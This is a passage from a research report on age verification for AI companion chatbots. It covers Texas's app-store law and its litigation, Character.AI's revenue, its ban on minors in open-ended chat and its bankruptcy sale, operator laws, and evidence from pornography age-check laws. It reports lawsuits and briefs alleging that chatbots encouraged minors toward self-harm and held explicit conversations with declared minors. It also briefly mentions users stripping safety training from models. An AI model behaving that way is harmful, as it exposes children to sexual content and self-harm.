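Her mother can later withdraw consent, and the store must tell the developer. The law also requires developers to notify the store before a significant change to their terms of service or privacy policy, and the store must then ask the parent for consent again. A change is significant if, for example, it affects the age rating, adds advertisements or materially alters how the app works. A developer that added a character like Ani to a homework chatbot would have altered how the app works, but it could argue that it had not changed its terms or privacy policy. Apple applies this duty more broadly, to significant changes in the app itself.

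### The courts disagree about bookstores and contracts

Two lawsuits challenged the law in October 2025. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Apple, Google and Amazon, filed one. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) accused Texas of imposing "a broad censorship regime on the entire universe of mobile apps". A student organisation and two minors filed the other.

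Judge Robert Pitman blocked the law on 23 December, nine days before it was due to take effect. Cobler and Nguyen (2026) report in *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect* that Pitman compared it to requiring every bookstore to check each customer's age at the door, and to get a parent's consent before a teenager could enter and again before a purchase. He applied strict scrutiny, partly because he thought the exemptions for emergency and testing apps favoured some content over other content. He also found parts of the law too vague, including its guidance on how to rate an app.

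Texas appealed, and on 28 May 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, suspended the injunction. The order was two paragraphs long and included no explanation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Lifts Block on Texas Age Requirements for Apps* (2026). Goldman objected in *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things* that an unexplained order is almost impossible to appeal. Goldman opposes all online age-check mandates, but this criticism would apply to an unexplained order about any law.

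The Fifth Circuit (2026) gave its reasons on 4 June, when it allowed Texas to enforce the law for the rest of the appeal. It found that Pitman had probably applied the wrong test. It reasoned that an app listing proposes a commercial transaction even if the app is free, because users pay with their personal data. A minor who downloads an app also accepts terms of service, some of which waive the right to sue. The court therefore treated SB 2420 as, at most, a regulation of commercial speech. Such regulations face only intermediate scrutiny, so Texas had to show only a "reasonable fit" between its goal and its method.

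The court thought that age checks, parental consent and ratings would probably meet that test. It read the emergency exemption as depending on why people need a service, not on what the service communicates. It said that a court could strike out the testing exemption and keep the rest. It also thought that Pitman had gone too far by barring Texas from enforcing the law against anyone, and that any injunction should have protected only the student plaintiffs and identified members of CCIA.

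Judge Haynes agreed to let the law take effect but did not join the reasoning, so only two judges endorsed that reasoning. They were also predicting the outcome of the appeal, not making a final decision.

CCIA and the students asked the Supreme Court to step in. Justice Samuel Alito denied their requests on 6 July in two one-sentence orders, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026). He gave no reasons, so the orders don't show whether the Court thinks the law is constitutional.

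A Fifth Circuit panel heard the appeal on 4 August. Texas's solicitor general, William Peterson, argued that an app store is more like a shopping mall than a bookstore. He said the law was "about entering contracts" and asked the judges to send the case back to Pitman with that guidance, according to *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks* (Sellers, 2026), which cites a report in the *Austin American-Statesman*. Swift (2026), in *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law*, thought the panel was considering his request.

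The Fifth Circuit does not appear to have ruled since. When CCIA (2026) announced a lawsuit against a similar Alabama law on 28 October, its account of the Texas case ended with the appeals court overriding Pitman's injunction.

The contract argument is fairly convincing for a companion service, where a 15-year-old may accept terms she does not understand, type private thoughts into the app and pay every month. It explains the age ratings less well, because they describe an app's content rather than its contract terms. The bookstore comparison is strongest for news apps, where a parent's refusal keeps a teenager from speech that the state has no power to ban. Because the strength of these arguments varies by app, the challengers could have trouble getting the whole law struck down. The Fifth Circuit noted that they must show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its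 constitutional ones.

### Privacy, adults and parents who would rather not be asked

Apple's main public objection is about privacy. The company complained when it described its plans for Texas in 2025 that people would have to hand over sensitive personal information "to download any app", even one for weather or sports scores (9to5Mac). Cook has suggested that parents instead give a child's age when they set up the child's account.

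SB 2420 addresses part of this objection. Stores may collect only the data they need for age checks, consent and compliance records, and must encrypt it in transit. Thurrott reports that Apple does not keep the card or ID details unless the user chooses to save them for another purpose. But the developer of any app an adult installs can still learn that the user is an adult, and Apple does not let people with new Texas accounts turn this off.

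Apple's Texas system accepts credit cards as well as government ID, and can rely on existing account data. PocketGamer.biz's *Google is rolling out age verification on the Play Store* lists selfies and age estimates based on email activity among Google's methods. Critics sometimes overstate what adults have to provide. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said Alabama's law would make all internet users "show government ID". An adult without a credit card or an ID could still have trouble opening an Apple account. *Paxton* upheld age checks only for sexual material, which a sports app does not contain.

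The law's breadth is harder to defend. Students Engaged in Advancing Texas' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) points out that people must prove their age even to download the ESPN app. NetChoice (2026), another technology trade group, told the Fifth Circuit that many Americans reach the internet mainly through apps, so limiting downloads limits speech that the First Amendment fully protects. The court's June order had already rejected a similar argument, reasoning that a company should not escape ordinary commercial regulation just because its products include some speech.

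A narrower law could cover only apps that offer personal or sexual conversation with a character. It would exempt sports and weather apps, but someone would have to decide which apps it covered. If legislators left that decision to developers, they would face the same problem that Grok's 12+ rating caused.

A broad consent rule may also make each approval less meaningful. Apple requires permission for every app, whatever its rating, so the mother in Houston gets the same kind of request for a calculator as for a companion app. If she receives dozens, she may stop reading the details.

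Some parents would prefer not to be asked to approve their children's apps. MediaPost's *App Store Restrictions Violate Parental Rights, Conservative Group Argues* (2026) reports that the conservative group Patriot Voices told the Supreme Court that the law "unconstitutionally intrudes" on parents' relationships with their children. A father who trusts his 17-year-old son to choose his own apps must still approve each one. Texas replies that without the law a child can agree to the sale of personal data, and see almost anything, before a parent finds out. That is a good reason to ask parents by default, but it does not explain why they cannot opt out.

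### Other states and Congress

Utah's law goes further than Texas's by covering people who already have accounts, according to CCIA (2026), which sued to block it. The legislature then took away the attorney general's power to enforce the law, leaving that to private lawsuits. CCIA's challenge ended because the group no longer had a state official to sue. App stores and developers must comply from 6 May 2027.

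Louisiana has delayed its law until 1 July 2027, and its attorney general will enforce it. An amendment lets developers rely on the stores' signals about age and parental consent. In both Louisiana and Utah, an app's rating must reflect its suitability for minors. Wiley Rein warns that developers could be liable for inaccurate ratings, which would give companion services a stronger reason to rate their apps honestly.

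Alabama's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Everett (2026), in *Apple and Google’s trade group sued Marshall over Meta-backed app store law*, reports that Apple and Google fought it, while Meta, X and Snap supported it. Those three run social networks and benefit when someone else has to check ages first. Attorney General Steve Marshall is asking the public how stores should check ages and keep minors from getting around the checks. He is accepting answers until 8 January, a week after the law takes effect. Until he adopts rules, stores can use commercially available methods.

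California took an approach closer to Cook's. Its Digital Age Assurance Act, signed in October 2025 and also due to begin on 1 January 2027, has the person who sets up a device enter the user's age or birth date. The operating system then sends apps an age signal. The law as passed does not require proof of age or a parent's consent for each download. It requires less of adults than the Texas law, but it depends on the person setting up the device to enter the correct age or birth date.

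Senator Mike Lee and Representative John James introduced a federal App Store Accountability Act in 2025. Like the Texas law, it would make app stores verify ages and obtain parental consent.

### What has changed since June

The law took effect abruptly. Apple had paused its preparations after Pitman's injunction (Choy, 2025, *Apple to Pause App Age Verification Plan After Texas Law Blocked*). Many other companies had also paused their work, according to Morrison Foerster's *Texas App Store Law Takes Effect After Fifth Circuit Stays Preliminary Injunction* (2026). On 3 June Apple told developers that the new rules would start the next day.

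Both stores applied the checks only to new accounts. Google sends age signals for eligible Texas users who opened their accounts after 28 May 2026, according to its developer guide, *Use Play Age Signals API (beta)*. Most Texans with a phone presumably already had an account, so the checks will have reached only a small share of them in the first months. That share should grow as more children get their first phones.

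Apple's signals may not have worked as it described. In *Age assurance in Texas*, a post on Apple's developer forum, one developer reported that some Texas users could decline to share their age range even when Apple's software marked it as required. The app would then receive no age range. The developer asked whether the rule applied only to certain accounts. The report comes from one company's tests, so it does not show how common the problem was.

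Google has since gone beyond what Texas requires. In July, Google (2026) announced that it would offer age signals worldwide. Its Restrict Minor Access tool also helps developers control who can find their apps. A companion service that wanted only adult users could use the tool to try to hide its Android app from minors, but Google leaves that choice to the developer.

The public evidence so far shows which features the stores have turned on, but not how many parents have refused a companion app or whether fewer Texas teenagers use one.

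### What the store cannot see

The age signal describes the account, which may not belong to the person holding the phone. The table shows what could happen if the 15-year-old in Houston used the same companion service in four ways.

| How she uses the service | What the service learns about her age from the store | Does SB 2420 make the store ask a parent? |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads the app with a new Texas account | 13 to 15 | Yes |
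| Downloads it with an account she opened in 2024 | Possibly nothing | No |
| Opens it on her father's tablet | Adult, or nothing | No |
| Opens the service's website in a browser | Nothing | No |

The store doesn't have to check the age on her 2024 account because that duty arises when someone creates an account. Her father may have downloaded the app on the tablet for himself, and the store cannot tell that his daughter is now using it.

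People can still use an AI companion service in a browser without the app store's age check, because SB 2420 applies only to services that distribute software to phones and tablets, and developers have duties only for apps they offer through a store.

A careful service could reduce this gap. If the girl first used the app, the service could put her account in a teen mode before deleting the age signal, because the law allows it to use the signal for default settings. The setting would then apply on the website when she logged in with the same account, but she could avoid it by creating a new one.

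The law also does little about what chatbots say. In its June order, the Fifth Circuit quoted a brief in which two child-protection groups said that chatbots had encouraged children towards self-harm inside apps that the stores presented as safe for young teenagers. SB 2420 gives parents the developer's rating and the reasons for it, but they have to decide whether to approve the app before their child's first conversation. If the developer describes its characters only as friends, parents may not learn that the characters also talk about sex. Knowingly misrepresenting a rating is illegal, but Texas would have to prove that the developer knew the rating was wrong.

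The age signal makes a new kind of test possible. Apple, Google or a Texas official could open a companion app on a test account in the 13-to-15 group and try to start a sexual conversation. If the chatbot went along, the tester would know the service had received a minor's age group and ignored it. A refusal would be weaker evidence, since the same chatbot might answer differently after a month of conversation with a real teenager.

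## Character.AI: a companion service that is free to use

Only a small share of Character.AI's users have ever paid for it, so for most users there is no payment for a payment firm to refuse. Former Google researchers founded the company in 2021. Users can make their own characters and publish them for others to talk to, as Giella (2026) explains in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The company barred minors from open-ended chats in November 2025 and filed for bankruptcy less than a year later.

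### What subscribers and advertisers paid

Character.AI had 20 million monthly users in February 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. It had about 139,000 paying subscribers in December 2024, according to *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, an article by Rijo (2026) for the marketing news site PPC Land. By those figures, about 0.7% of users paid.

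In a sworn declaration in the bankruptcy case in October 2026, chief executive Colin Adams said that the service had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of 120 minutes a day on it. Subscriptions brought in $2.8 million in August 2026. At $9.99 each, that would be about 280,000 subscribers, or 2.3% of users. The true share could be somewhat different, because the declaration gives no subscriber count and some subscribers may have paid a different price.

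Advertising revenue grew faster than subscription revenue. Character.AI launched in-app ads in mid-2025, and Rijo reports that monthly ad revenue rose from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026, when ads provided 47% of the company's $5.3 million in monthly revenue. The company also added in-app purchases in early 2026. Since subscriptions and ads account for the whole August total, those purchases either earned very little or are counted as subscriptions or ads.

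According to *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026), Stripe passed on payments for subscriptions to Character.AI's online platform, and Apple and Google passed on what users spent through the app. Advertising partners paid by ACH, the American system for transfers between bank accounts, so their money did not pass through a card network.

If Stripe and both app stores had stopped collecting payments for Character.AI in August 2026, the company would have lost about $2.8 million a month. It could still have received the $2.5 million from advertisers, and a 14-year-old on the free tier could have kept chatting. The cut-off would have affected paying customers first, and most of those with credit cards were presumably adults.

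A payment processor's threat to cut off Character.AI would still have been powerful. The company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). That is about $7 million a month, or 58 cents for each of 12 million users. Ads earned only about 21 cents per user, so it could hardly afford to lose its subscribers. A processor could have demanded age checks for everyone, including people who paid nothing, much as Civitai restricted its free credits to win back card payments. But the processor would have had to threaten the entire service, and it would have needed a reason to do so.

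An advertising network has a more direct connection to free users, because it pays to reach them. In March 2026 Character.AI signed an amended revenue-sharing deal with a company described in the declaration as "a leading online advertisement provider". Such a provider could make age checks a condition of its payments, but neither the card networks' rules for adult sellers nor the Texas app-store law would require it to.

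### Lawsuits, regulators and the end of open-ended chat

Pressure on Character.AI over minors increased in October 2024, when the family of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued the company. The suit alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally dependent and sexually exploitative relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. A Texas mother filed another suit that December. The Record, a news site, reports that lawsuits have accused the company of contributing to at least two teenagers' suicides.

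Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation of Character.AI and 14 other companies in the same week as the Texas suit, according to GigaLaw's *Texas Investigating Character.ai, Other Services Over Policies for Minors* (2024). In his announcement, Paxton relied on two laws about personal data, one of which requires companies to give parents tools to control a child's privacy settings. Illinois and several other states began investigating after the first lawsuit over a death, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

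On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that they could chat for up to two hours a day until then, and that the company planned to lower this limit over the following weeks. Minors could still use the service's games and storytelling features, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.

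In an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Scratch That*, the company attributed the change to news reports and regulators' questions about what teenagers might encounter and how open-ended chat might affect them. The lawsuits probably mattered too, though the company had good reason not to say so while defending itself in court. The suits, investigations and press coverage overlapped, so it is hard to say which had the most influence.

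The change did not satisfy the states. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued the company on 8 January, alleging that the service exposed minors to sexual conduct and encouraged self-harm. Other states negotiated with the company over safety terms but had not reached an agreement when it filed for bankruptcy.

### How the company told adults from minors

To remove minors from open-ended chat, Character.AI had to know which users were minors. According to its own records, it had more than 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025, and more than 2.1 million of them had a declared age under 18. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) takes these figures from a notice the states filed in the bankruptcy case. The states argued that the company had lacked adequate age verification from 2022 through 2025 and had therefore probably classified a significant amount of minors' data as adult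 data.

About 9.7% of those accounts declared an age under 18. The company's chief executive said in October 2025 that around 10% of monthly users were minors, according to eWeek. If his estimate also relied on declared ages, the match is not evidence that either figure is right, because both would count a child who claimed to be 21 as an adult.

PPC Land reports that Character.AI chatbots, including one named "CEO", had explicit conversations with a user even though the user had declared they were a minor.

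For the November 2025 change, Character.AI introduced a system to estimate or check users' ages and sort them into age groups. It combined the company's own tools with checks by Persona, the firm Chen writes for, according to Particle.news' *Character.AI to End Open-Ended Chats for Minors by Nov. 25*. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that the plan immediately raised questions about how well the checks would work, although child-safety advocates praised the decision itself.

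The states allege in their notice that the restriction applied only to users whom the company correctly identified as minors, that users could get around it, and that it did not cover a feature called Stories. The notice does not include an error rate for identifying minors.

On a service this large, even a fairly accurate age check makes many mistakes. With 20 million users, 10% of them minors, a check that missed one minor in ten would leave 200,000 of them in adult chat. If it also mistook one adult in 20 for a minor, 900,000 adults would lose access or have to prove their age. These error rates are invented for illustration, but a company might hesitate to make its check stricter because catching more minors usually means stopping more adults too.

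### Whether a payment firm or app store played a part

The app stores helped Character.AI find users. Appfigures' *How Big is Character AI* (2024) estimates that the app was downloaded 35 million times between its release in May 2023 and October 2024, with about 71% of those downloads from Google Play. PPC Land says that the service marketed itself to children under 13 until July 2024 and had a 12+ age rating in app stores.

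None of the reasons Character.AI gave for ending open-ended chat involved a card network, payment processor or app store. Stripe, Apple and Google were still among its sources of revenue when it went bankrupt, so they had not permanently cut it off. One of them may have applied pressure privately, as Apple did with Grok, but there is much stronger evidence that regulators changed how the service treated minors.

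### Duties that lawmakers place on operators

Legislators have increasingly regulated the companies that run chatbots directly, calling them "operators" in these laws. This avoids the free-user problem because an operator has to deal with every user, paying or not.

| Measure | Status | What the operator must do about age |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | Protect users it knows are minors |
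| Colorado HB 26-1263 | Begins 1 January 2027 | Estimate users' ages by commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods |
| Georgia SB 540 | Passed | Check age before showing synthetic sexually explicit content |
| Federal GUARD Act, 2026 substitute | Not law by 20 August 2026 | Verify with reasonable certainty that every companion user is an adult |

California's SB 243, enacted in 2025, was the first state law written specifically for companion chatbots. It requires operators to make disclosures and respond to users in distress. It also adds protections for minors, but these depend on the operator knowing that a user is a minor, and the law does not require a general age check. An age signal from an app store could give the operator that knowledge. Anyone injured by a violation can sue the operator.

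Colorado's law requires operators to estimate users' ages but doesn't prescribe a technology. Operators must also give minors and parents privacy controls and report annually to the state's attorney general. Georgia's law lets an operator use "age estimation, account-based assurance, or identity-based verification where necessary". It also restricts features that simulate a relationship with a minor and requires chatbots to remind minors every hour that they are talking to an AI. Chen, whose employer sells age checks, describes both laws as imposing duties on operators, mentions none for payment firms or app stores, and doesn't say who would enforce either law.

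A Michigan bill, SB 760, would forbid a chatbot to simulate companionship or romance unless the operator actually knew that the user was an adult. An operator that learned nothing about a user would therefore have to treat that user as a child, whereas California's law imposes fewer duties on such an operator.

The substitute text of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), offered by Senator Josh Hawley, is stricter still. It would require everyone who uses an AI companion to have an account. When the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, operators would have to freeze each existing companion account until its user proved they were an adult. New users would have to pass an age check when they opened an account, and operators would have to repeat the check periodically, at intervals the bill does not specify. A 14-year-old who wanted to use Character.AI for free would therefore face the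 check before her first message, as callers without a credit card did under the dial-a-porn rules.

The bill would allow age checks that use government identification or "any other commercially reasonable method" that can establish whether someone is an adult. It would also allow age information from a bank or credit card account, a device's operating system or an app store account, if that information comes from verified identification. Entering a birth date or ticking a box would not be enough.

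A card must meet a stricter test under this wording than under the telephone rule. An operator that relied on this option would need the bank to pass on the account holder's age, not just approve a payment. A birth date typed into an app store account would not qualify either. Apple's Texas checks might qualify under the broader "commercially reasonable" option, even when they do not involve identification.

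The bill does not require banks or app stores to supply any of this information. Its duties fall on anyone who "makes publicly available" a chatbot to consumers, which Apple arguably does by distributing an app. But Apple cannot freeze accounts on Character.AI's own computers, so these duties appear to fall on the operator. An operator could hire another company to check ages but would still be liable under the bill. Texas's app-store law is more lenient toward developers that rely on a store's age signal.

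The US attorney general could sue for civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation, and state attorneys general could seek court orders. A separate criminal provision would apply to all AI chatbots, including general assistants. It would allow a fine of up to $250,000 for making a chatbot available while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct.

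The bill would not stop a girl from using her father's verified account, at least until the next age check. It would also bar adults who could not or would not prove their age, even from companions that never discuss sex. *Paxton* did not decide whether a state or Congress may require age checks for friendly conversation.

### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and told subscribers that billing would continue unchanged for the time being. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that lists high costs first among the causes and attributes part of those costs to potential litigation liabilities and dealings with regulators.

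Character.AI's costs were a serious problem before the first lawsuit over a death. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, while subscriptions brought in about $0.6 million that January. It later cut its computing bill by using cheaper hardware and adapting models that other developers had released, but in August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company considered its legal costs a contributing cause of its bankruptcy but described its business as unsustainable even without them.

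The loss of teenage users does not explain the failure well either. Monthly users fell from about 20 million in 2025 to the 12 million reported in the declaration, but if the company's 10% estimate was right, only about two million of the 20 million were minors. Monthly revenue also peaked in August 2026, nine months after the restriction took full effect. Revenue might have been higher if teenagers had still been chatting and seeing ads, but probably not by enough to cover losses of that size.

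Character.AI's banker said that litigation and regulation had put off bidders (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*). Lawsuits and regulation may therefore have hastened the bankruptcy by keeping out new money. Insurers reimbursed the company for some of its settlements.

### The December sale and minors' accounts

On 14 October, attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia set out conditions for any buyer, including age checks that did not rely solely on a declared birth date and limits on minors' open-ended chat. They pointed out that Character.AI's own restriction was voluntary and that a buyer could reverse it. By then the company had lost most of its employees to Disney. Of the 18 who remained, six worked on platform safety, according to Rijo.

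In November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the planned auction. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), they objected that an anonymous buyer could obtain users' chat histories, including those of minors. Some of the chats were sexually explicit or included things users had told characters posing as therapists.

On 2 December, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for its platform. The winning bid was more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and certain legal claims. The court still has to approve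 both deals at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around 31 December.

The buyer intends to keep the service running and will receive adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories. The company says it will not transfer the accounts of users under 18 or any associated data, but it does not say whether it will delete them. The buyer has promised to maintain the platform's safety standards, but the announcement does not mention the ban on open-ended chat for minors.

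The exclusion also depends on the same age records that the states called unreliable. If a 15-year-old told Character.AI that she was 21 and its later checks missed her, the company would treat her as an adult and transfer her conversations to the new owner.

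## Companion sites outside the app stores and mainstream card processing

After Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, teenagers asked on Reddit for alternatives, and developers of smaller companion sites advertised to them there. A developer who sells only through a website doesn't need approval from Apple or Google and doesn't get users' ages from an app store. The card networks' rules still apply if the site takes cards, but many of its users may never pay.

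### Who runs the sites

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes four small services. Noé Campo built Seewa AI in Paris in three weeks and launched it in March 2026. When he spoke to the Bureau, it had nearly 400 users and earned about $100 a month. Users get ten free messages a day and can subscribe for $12.49 or $24.99 a month. Eight subscribers at the lower price would bring in $100, so probably no more than about 2% of users were paying.

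HereHaven, which Dennis Colley launched from Canada in January, gives everyone unlimited free messages. Subscribers get longer replies and can hold several chats with the same character. Colley said his core users were "16 to 25, give or take" and that he was trying to attract people leaving Character.AI. Minh Luong ran OpenCharacter alone from London until he sold it. He said it had 100,000 users and that most chats were romantic or sexual role-play. He also said the users tended to be young, but the site collected no data on age.

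Other services are much larger. Joi.com had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including 100,000 to 300,000 in Britain, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). Chub AI, a site with few restrictions on its characters, charged from $5 a month in 2024. Some of those characters were girls under 15 in a brothel, according to Weiss and Sternlicht's *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions* (2024).

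*Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) gives the best count of the wider market. It covers 110 platforms, 49 of them built for romance or sex, using web-traffic estimates for January to March 2025. Those 49 drew about 29 million visitors a month, more than twice as many as services that mixed romance with other uses. But their visitors came back about three times a month, compared with 16 for the mixed services.

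Qian and colleagues also estimate that people in Britain make 46 to 91 million visits a month to AI companions, a range the Bureau repeats. This range includes companion-like use of general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The romantic and sexual sites received 5.2 million of those visits.

### The age check a new user meets

Many of these sites check a new user's age only with a tick box. Qian and colleagues read the policies of the companion services most visited from Britain and found weak age checks at 15 of the 16 services that had published policies. Some sexual sites had visitors confirm their age by pressing a single button, and some showed explicit images before asking anything.

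Other sites limit explicit content to paying subscribers. Payment then serves as the age check, as under the dial-a-porn rules, but the check is weak if the site accepts debit or gift cards.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety (2026), questioned Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI in October 2025. None had a robust age check. They relied on app-store ratings, which services sold only on the web don't have, or on the age users declared at sign-up.

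The people who run these sites can often see more than any payment firm. Campo and Luong both read users' conversations, and when a user stops replying, Campo's software sends an email based on their last chat. With 400 users, an operator like Campo could notice one who mentions a school timetable, but Luong could not have read every conversation among 100,000.

British law covers these services unevenly. Under the Online Safety Act, sites that allow pornography must use highly effective age checks. Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026) concerns whether Novi, which owns Joi.com, has done so. But Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that the Act does not cover a chatbot that talks only to its user, does not search multiple websites and cannot generate pornography. In June 2026 the government announced a ban on "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s,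 according to McStay's *Intimate functionality* (2026).

### How sellers get around payment firms and stores

An adult site that mainstream processors refuse can still take Visa and Mastercard, legally and within the card networks' rules, by using a specialist processor. The specialist works with a bank that accepts adult sellers, registers the site under code 5967 and charges more for the risk. The networks' rules do not generally require the site to check its customers' ages, so moving to a specialist may change the site's costs and paperwork without protecting a 14-year-old subscriber.

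Some sellers instead hide what they sell. A companion site can describe itself to its acquirer as entertainment software, and its home page may fit that description if the sexual content appears only in private chats. The four services the Bureau describes show that companions are sold outside the app stores. The Bureau does not name their payment firms, so its account does not show whether the owners use the wrong merchant category code.

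Miscoding is also risky because an acquirer that closes the account may list the seller in MATCH, the Mastercard database that other acquirers check. Opening a new site under another name may not get the owners a new account, because Mastercard's registration questions cover their earlier businesses.

Customers who use cryptocurrency pay the seller directly, so there is no acquirer, category code or chargeback. But most customers first have to buy the currency, and exchanges that follow anti-money-laundering rules ask for identification, which makes this an awkward way to pay for children and many adults. Civitai lost about half its buyers after it turned to gift cards and cryptocurrency, though new content rules may have contributed.

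State and national regulators find it harder to fine a foreign company. Being foreign offers less protection from Visa and Mastercard, which can penalise the seller's acquirer in whatever country the acquirer operates. But a foreign site funded by advertising may have no card account to lose.

Users can also run companions themselves, without a seller. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on a suitable computer. A user who does this needs no subscription or store account, and no company receives the conversation or can be told to check the user's age. OpenCharacter offered something in between, letting users connect their own models, including some that people had stripped of safety training. Cristina López G, a former analyst at the research company Graphika, told the Bureau that some users form communities to teach one another to build unrestricted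 chatbots. Running a private model takes more equipment and patience than opening a website, which probably keeps out many casual users, but a determined teenager could do it.

Website owners still need ways to attract users. Campo promotes Seewa on a list of more than 40 Reddit pages and on Discord, a chat platform. Luong says he gained his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. Those platforms could affect free sites that card networks have no power over.

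Australia is considering something similar with search engines. Since 9 March 2026, companion services there have had to keep pornography and other harmful material from under-18s or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The Star's *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* (2026) reports that eSafety may also act against these two kinds of "gatekeeper" services. Removing a site from search results would make it harder to find, but would not have stopped Seewa, which started with no search presence.

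### What happened when states required age checks for pornography

No comparable study has measured how users move between companion services. The closest evidence comes from American age-check laws for pornography sites, which began with Louisiana's in January 2023. Pornhub checked ages in Louisiana but blocked everyone in most other states that passed such laws. XVideos, a large competitor based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws.

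In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) used Google searches to study how people responded to state age-verification laws. They estimated how much people in each state would have searched without the law, using states that had not passed one and whose earlier searches had followed a similar trend. They registered their predictions and main method in advance. Over the three months after the laws took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than expected, while searches for XVideos were 48.1% higher. Searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be somewhere else, were 23.6% higher than expected.

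The first two percentages are not directly comparable, because Google scores each search term against its own busiest week, so one point may represent far more searches for one site than for the other. Their similar size therefore does not show that almost everyone who left Pornhub went to XVideos. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, found that searches closely tracked estimated visits to the two sites. This makes the direction of the change credible, but searches do not measure how long people watched.

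VPNs also obscure where searches come from. Google locates a search by the internet address it was sent from, so if a Texan uses a VPN server in New York, Google counts the search as coming from New York. A rise in searches for VPNs doesn't show how many people installed one, or why.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided much of this by studying the browsing records of about 550,000 American adults from 2022 to 2024. The company that collected the records knew each device's home location, so the researchers could still see visits made through a VPN. They compared devices in states where Pornhub had shut down with devices in states where it had not, from 16 weeks before each shutdown to eight weeks after.

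The table shows what happened to time spent on the 25 largest adult sites. "Complying sites" here includes those that blocked a state entirely.

| What happened to the time | Share of time on all 25 sites | Share of time on complying sites |
|---|---|---|
| It was already on sites that ignored the law | About 50% | Does not apply |
| It stayed on complying sites, mostly through VPNs | About 30% | 59% |
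| It moved to sites that ignored the law | About 10% | 21% |
| It stopped | About 10% | 21% |

Brown and colleagues estimated VPN use indirectly. They could not see whether a device was using a VPN, so they attributed the time still spent on blocked sites to VPNs. They also could not see private browsing, and 87% of the devices were desktop computers, although most people watch pornography on phones. The shares may therefore differ in the wider population.

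Even so, the study gives a much better idea of displacement than the search data. The laws reduced viewing, but most of it continued, and the most common way around the laws was to use sites that had never complied. People did not move in noticeable numbers to obscure sites outside the top 25, perhaps because XVideos and its sister site XNXX were large, free and easy to reach.

### What the studies leave open about minors

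The laws aimed to protect children, but neither study measured children's behavior separately. Google does not divide its search data by age, so a 51% fall in searches for Pornhub could reflect a change among many teenagers or very few. The browsing panel contained only adults.

Brown and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of the laws' effect on minors and found it inconclusive. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more. If teenagers behave like young adults, the laws would have had a smaller effect on them too. But desktop viewing fell more in homes with children than in homes without, which suggests a larger effect on minors if children were using the family computer.

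The Phoenix Center, a policy research group, argues that minors are especially good at using VPNs, so age checks may restrict adults more than children. Its data, Google searches for "VPN" and "free porn", cannot establish that. City, University of London's *Four in five UK 16 and 17-year-olds have seen online pornography* (2021) offers some support. It reports that 46% of the teenagers surveyed had used a VPN or the Tor browser, which also hides a user's location. The survey shows that many older teenagers could get around a location block, but not how many would do so to reach a particular site, and it did not include 13-year-olds.

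Brown and colleagues point out that device-based age checks could still work when someone uses a VPN, because a phone can send an age signal wherever its connection appears to come from. But these checks would not stop people from moving to a site that ignores the signal.

Companion services may lose users differently than pornography sites do. Half of pornography viewing was on sites that ignored the law. If the weak checks that Qian and colleagues found are typical, an even larger share of companion use could start out on services that don't comply. However, a user may be reluctant to abandon a character after months of conversation, while pornography sites are easy to replace.

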